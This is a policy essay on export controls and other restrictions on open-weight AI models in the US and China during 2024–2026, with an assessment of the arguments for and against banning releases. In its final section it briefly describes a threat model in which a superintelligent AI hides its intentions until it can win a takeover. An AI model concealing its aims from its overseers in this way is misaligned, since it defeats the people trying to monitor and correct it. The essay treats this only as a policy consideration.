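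The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Collecting evidence would include research on particular models and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, even of closed models. Officials would use the evidence to track indicators such as how long open models took to gain abilities that leading closed models already had, and how models scored on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, with thresholds that officials still had to develop. If the indicators showed enough danger, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

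The lag between closed and open models is a useful indicator because officials can see a danger in a closed model before open models reach it. If a closed model learns to break into well-protected networks in June and open models usually follow six months later, officials have until about December to respond. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might increase the lag. Since then the lag has not grown steadily, and in hacking it has shrunk.

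Six months is also little time for a government to test the closed model, agree on what the results mean and put a restriction into force. Even then, the restriction would not bind a Chinese developer. The NTIA acknowledged a more basic problem, which is that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that justified a restriction might arise only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability.

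The executive order's definition of a dangerous model also had a gap. It covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. The phrase "could be easily modified" allowed for cases like Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights supported far more ability than Meta's version displayed. But the size requirement excluded smaller models that could match it on some tasks. Within a year of the 405B model's release, a Llama model with 8 billion weights beat it at competition mathematics after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

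President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but some of the monitoring continued. For example, the Commerce Department's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much more specific about which ingredients were critical. The rule extended existing controls on advanced chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each main provision implied a different view of what a rival lacked.

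| Provision | What it implied |
|---|---|
| A licence to export advanced chips | Compute is scarce, and a rival cannot easily replace it |
| A licence to export closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Weights are critical if they took a great deal of compute to produce |
| No control on published weights | Withholding them would cost more than it would gain, at least for now |
| No control on closed weights less powerful than the best open model | Weights stop being critical once a better free substitute exists |

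By a common approximation, training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, which agrees with Meta's own figure. The largest well-known open model was therefore below the threshold by a factor of 2.6.

A compute threshold is easy to write into law, and a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for ability. DeepSeek published R1 one week after the administration announced the rule. R1's base model used 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 still came close to OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result,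 which makes a fixed threshold easier to stay under.

Because published weights were exempt, a company might need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but could post the same weights online for everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the rule therefore covered only a narrow class of models and left most open development uncontrolled. The exemption is easier to defend if the rule was meant to stop theft and secret transfers. A company with weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars rarely wants to give them away, and American export law has long treated published information differently from private information.

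The provision about the best open model followed the logic of marginal risk, sparing companies from having to guard weights that gave a thief nothing new. But it also let any developer in the world weaken the American control by publishing a strong model, which would have freed more closed models from the licence requirement, whether or not those closed models were safe. Raman and colleagues later warned about the same kind of moving baseline.

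On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. Because these objections concerned business and diplomacy, the withdrawal provides little evidence about whether weights above the threshold were critical.

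### Treating access to a model as an export

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It later restored access.

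The directive implied that using a model through a website could transfer something critical even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The accusations of distillation give this some support, because a rival can use a model's answers to help train its own. But the accusations don't fit easily into existing law. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations do not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release of technology. The regulations also distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the version a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay compares this reconstruction to distillation, which is also a slow and imperfect way to recover what the owner has withheld.

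The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Lawfare presents the events of those weeks as evidence against the belief that denying rivals access to American models keeps the United States ahead. One release is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive, so the timing cannot show whether denying access slows development of the next model. The release does show that foreign customers had an alternative, and that a control aimed at one company would have a limited effect on them.

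### The dispute of summer 2026

By July the argument in Washington had moved to Chinese open-weight models, especially Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare also describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. The officials were therefore responding to how Chinese developers had obtained their models' abilities, while much of the public debate was about how criminals might use them. Sanctions might deter distillation, but people who had already downloaded K3 would still have it.

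Technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft (2026) published. It argued that the United States would lead in AI by building a strong open ecosystem that reached every part of the economy, and compared the choice to earlier decisions about open-source software. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed the letter, and OpenAI and Amazon also signed. Many of them sell chips or cloud services for running open models, so they had commercial reasons to support it.

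Anthropic did not sign the letter. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the company made an "ambiguous" statement supporting open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander thought neither the statement nor the letter dealt with the hard part, which was that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's simulated networks arrived about three months later. Anthropic's position makes the release decision depend on a test of ability, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, but it does not specify the test or the score.

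Opponents of new restrictions also argued that users could turn to substitutes. Just Security published the view that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably could not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers potentially the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. The argument about substitutes is strong where an equally good Chinese model already exists. It is weaker if an American company would be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, because that release would create the substitute that others could then cite.

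A third position, published in Tech Policy Press, was that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, just like the developers of closed models. This would regulate the danger without naming weights as the critical ingredient. But many of the usual ways to reduce a risk, such as monitoring users and closing accounts, are unavailable once the weights are released. Holding open and closed models to the same standard could therefore prevent developers from publishing the most capable models, even without an explicit ban in the law.

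Some members of the Trump administration leaned towards restrictions because of competition with China, but as of August they had not asked for a full ban.

### China's draft controls

How much a ban on American releases would achieve depends heavily on what Beijing allows. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing had not decided. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster inferred that officials had not seen an unacceptable risk in the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, since they could have blocked them.

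They also had reasons to welcome it. Open models had brought Chinese companies customers, investment and talented staff, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. If a company was short of chips, users could run its models on their own hardware. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because the best models need expensive hardware and China watches its internet closely. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to end it.

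On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the proposal's exact criteria, some of which appear below.

| Technology | Criterion | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on major public tests | Licence |
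| AI agents | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 60 agents working at once and at least 200 tools | Licence |
| Methods for building computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Any size | Ban |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three criteria to require a licence. This guards against the weakness of the American threshold, because an efficient model like R1 could use little compute and still reach the top ten. But a model's rank falls as competitors improve, so a developer could wait until its model dropped to eleventh place and then export the same weights without a licence, if the model was also below the other two limits.

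The draft treats data, methods and weights as possible critical ingredients. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting agents that serve national defence or essential information systems. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and paid programming services. China thus judged that a model's answers were not critical, four months after Washington had treated access to Claude as an export. Selling the service while guarding the know-how resembles Bucy's approach.

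Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt, so the rule would not apply to K3's published weights. It could apply to a new model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Token Runner explains that new open releases are not exempt but would qualify for automatic licensing. The licensing may be a formality, but it would give the ministry notice of each release and a procedure it could tighten later.

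One duty, to register before exporting anything on the draft list, took effect at once, and within about a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministries were still accepting comments, so the draft had not stopped near-frontier releases by then.

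CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* nevertheless describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Reuters had already reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. If China did close its best models, countries that rely on downloading them would have to use weaker models or pay for access to closed ones. The argument that an American restriction would achieve nothing would also be much less convincing, because the main source of substitutes would be gone.

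### Where controls can still take effect

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These controls have to apply before anyone downloads the weights. A government could limit the chips used to train a model, the answers a rival collects from it to train another model by distillation, or the publication of the weights.

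Chips are the easiest of these to control, because few companies make the best ones and a smuggler can't copy them. But a developer doesn't need to import chips if it can use them over the internet, as the White House alleged Moonshot had done through servers in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, which CNAS has analysed. Limits on compute act slowly and don't affect weights that already exist. They may delay the next model, but they also slow Chinese models that would have been harmless.

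Requiring a licence to publish model weights would regulate their release directly, but could violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

An earlier dispute about encryption suggests what those protections might be. In the 1990s the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, since programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to justify a refusal in court. The court later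 withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because nobody can learn what the author thinks by reading billions of numbers, and in that respect they are closer to object code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might count that as communication. A law that set a specific danger threshold, a short deadline and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than one that let officials refuse any model they disliked. It would also need a way to identify critical ingredients in advance, which the lists of the 1980s lacked.

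### Whether to wait for a first serious incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander argues that people worried about AI should not use their political influence to seek a ban on open weights now. He thinks societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after the first one, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident. He therefore thinks that acting in advance justifies using that influence only when waiting for the first incident would be too late. He believes this would be true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

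He does not think this is true of hacking or terrorism. He expects governments would restrict open models after the first damaging hacks, long before the internet collapsed. Similarly, AI would make biological attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and governments would ban open models after the first small AI-assisted attack. Until then, people would keep the benefits of owning their AI rather than renting it from a few companies, and defenders would have a chance to prove him wrong. He also expects closed models, if companies can make them safe, to give about six months' warning of what open models will do.

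Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, and serious attempts occurred at random about once every two years, the interval would last three years and there would be a 22% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in that time. If each doubling took only one month, the interval would last nine months and that chance would rise to 69%.

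Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts became three times as common, the 69% would fall to about 32%. He also thinks hacking alone would get people's attention. Both claims are plausible, but a hacking disaster might lead to a law about hacking tests that did not cover biology, much as the narrow export controls after 2018 covered only the uses officials had in mind.

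*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall released weights and that current governance is not equipped for the risks. The inability to recall weights matters more for Alexander's plan than he allows. Suppose an attacker uses a model released a year earlier, and open models have become twice as dangerous every four months since. The best open model would then be eight times as dangerous as the one used in the attack, and a ban would leave it in circulation. A ban after the first incident would limit later harm only if the models people had already downloaded were not much more dangerous than the one used in that incident.

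Some attackers would also avoid giving a warning. A state that used open weights to develop a weapon, as Ngo feared North Korea might, would have strong reason to keep its progress secret until it was ready. Alexander's examples are mostly criminals and terrorists, whose early failures the public would hear about. His case for waiting is therefore strongest for ordinary hacking, where attacks are constant and investigators can trace some of them to particular models. For biology, his case requires confidence that a visible failure will come before the first success.
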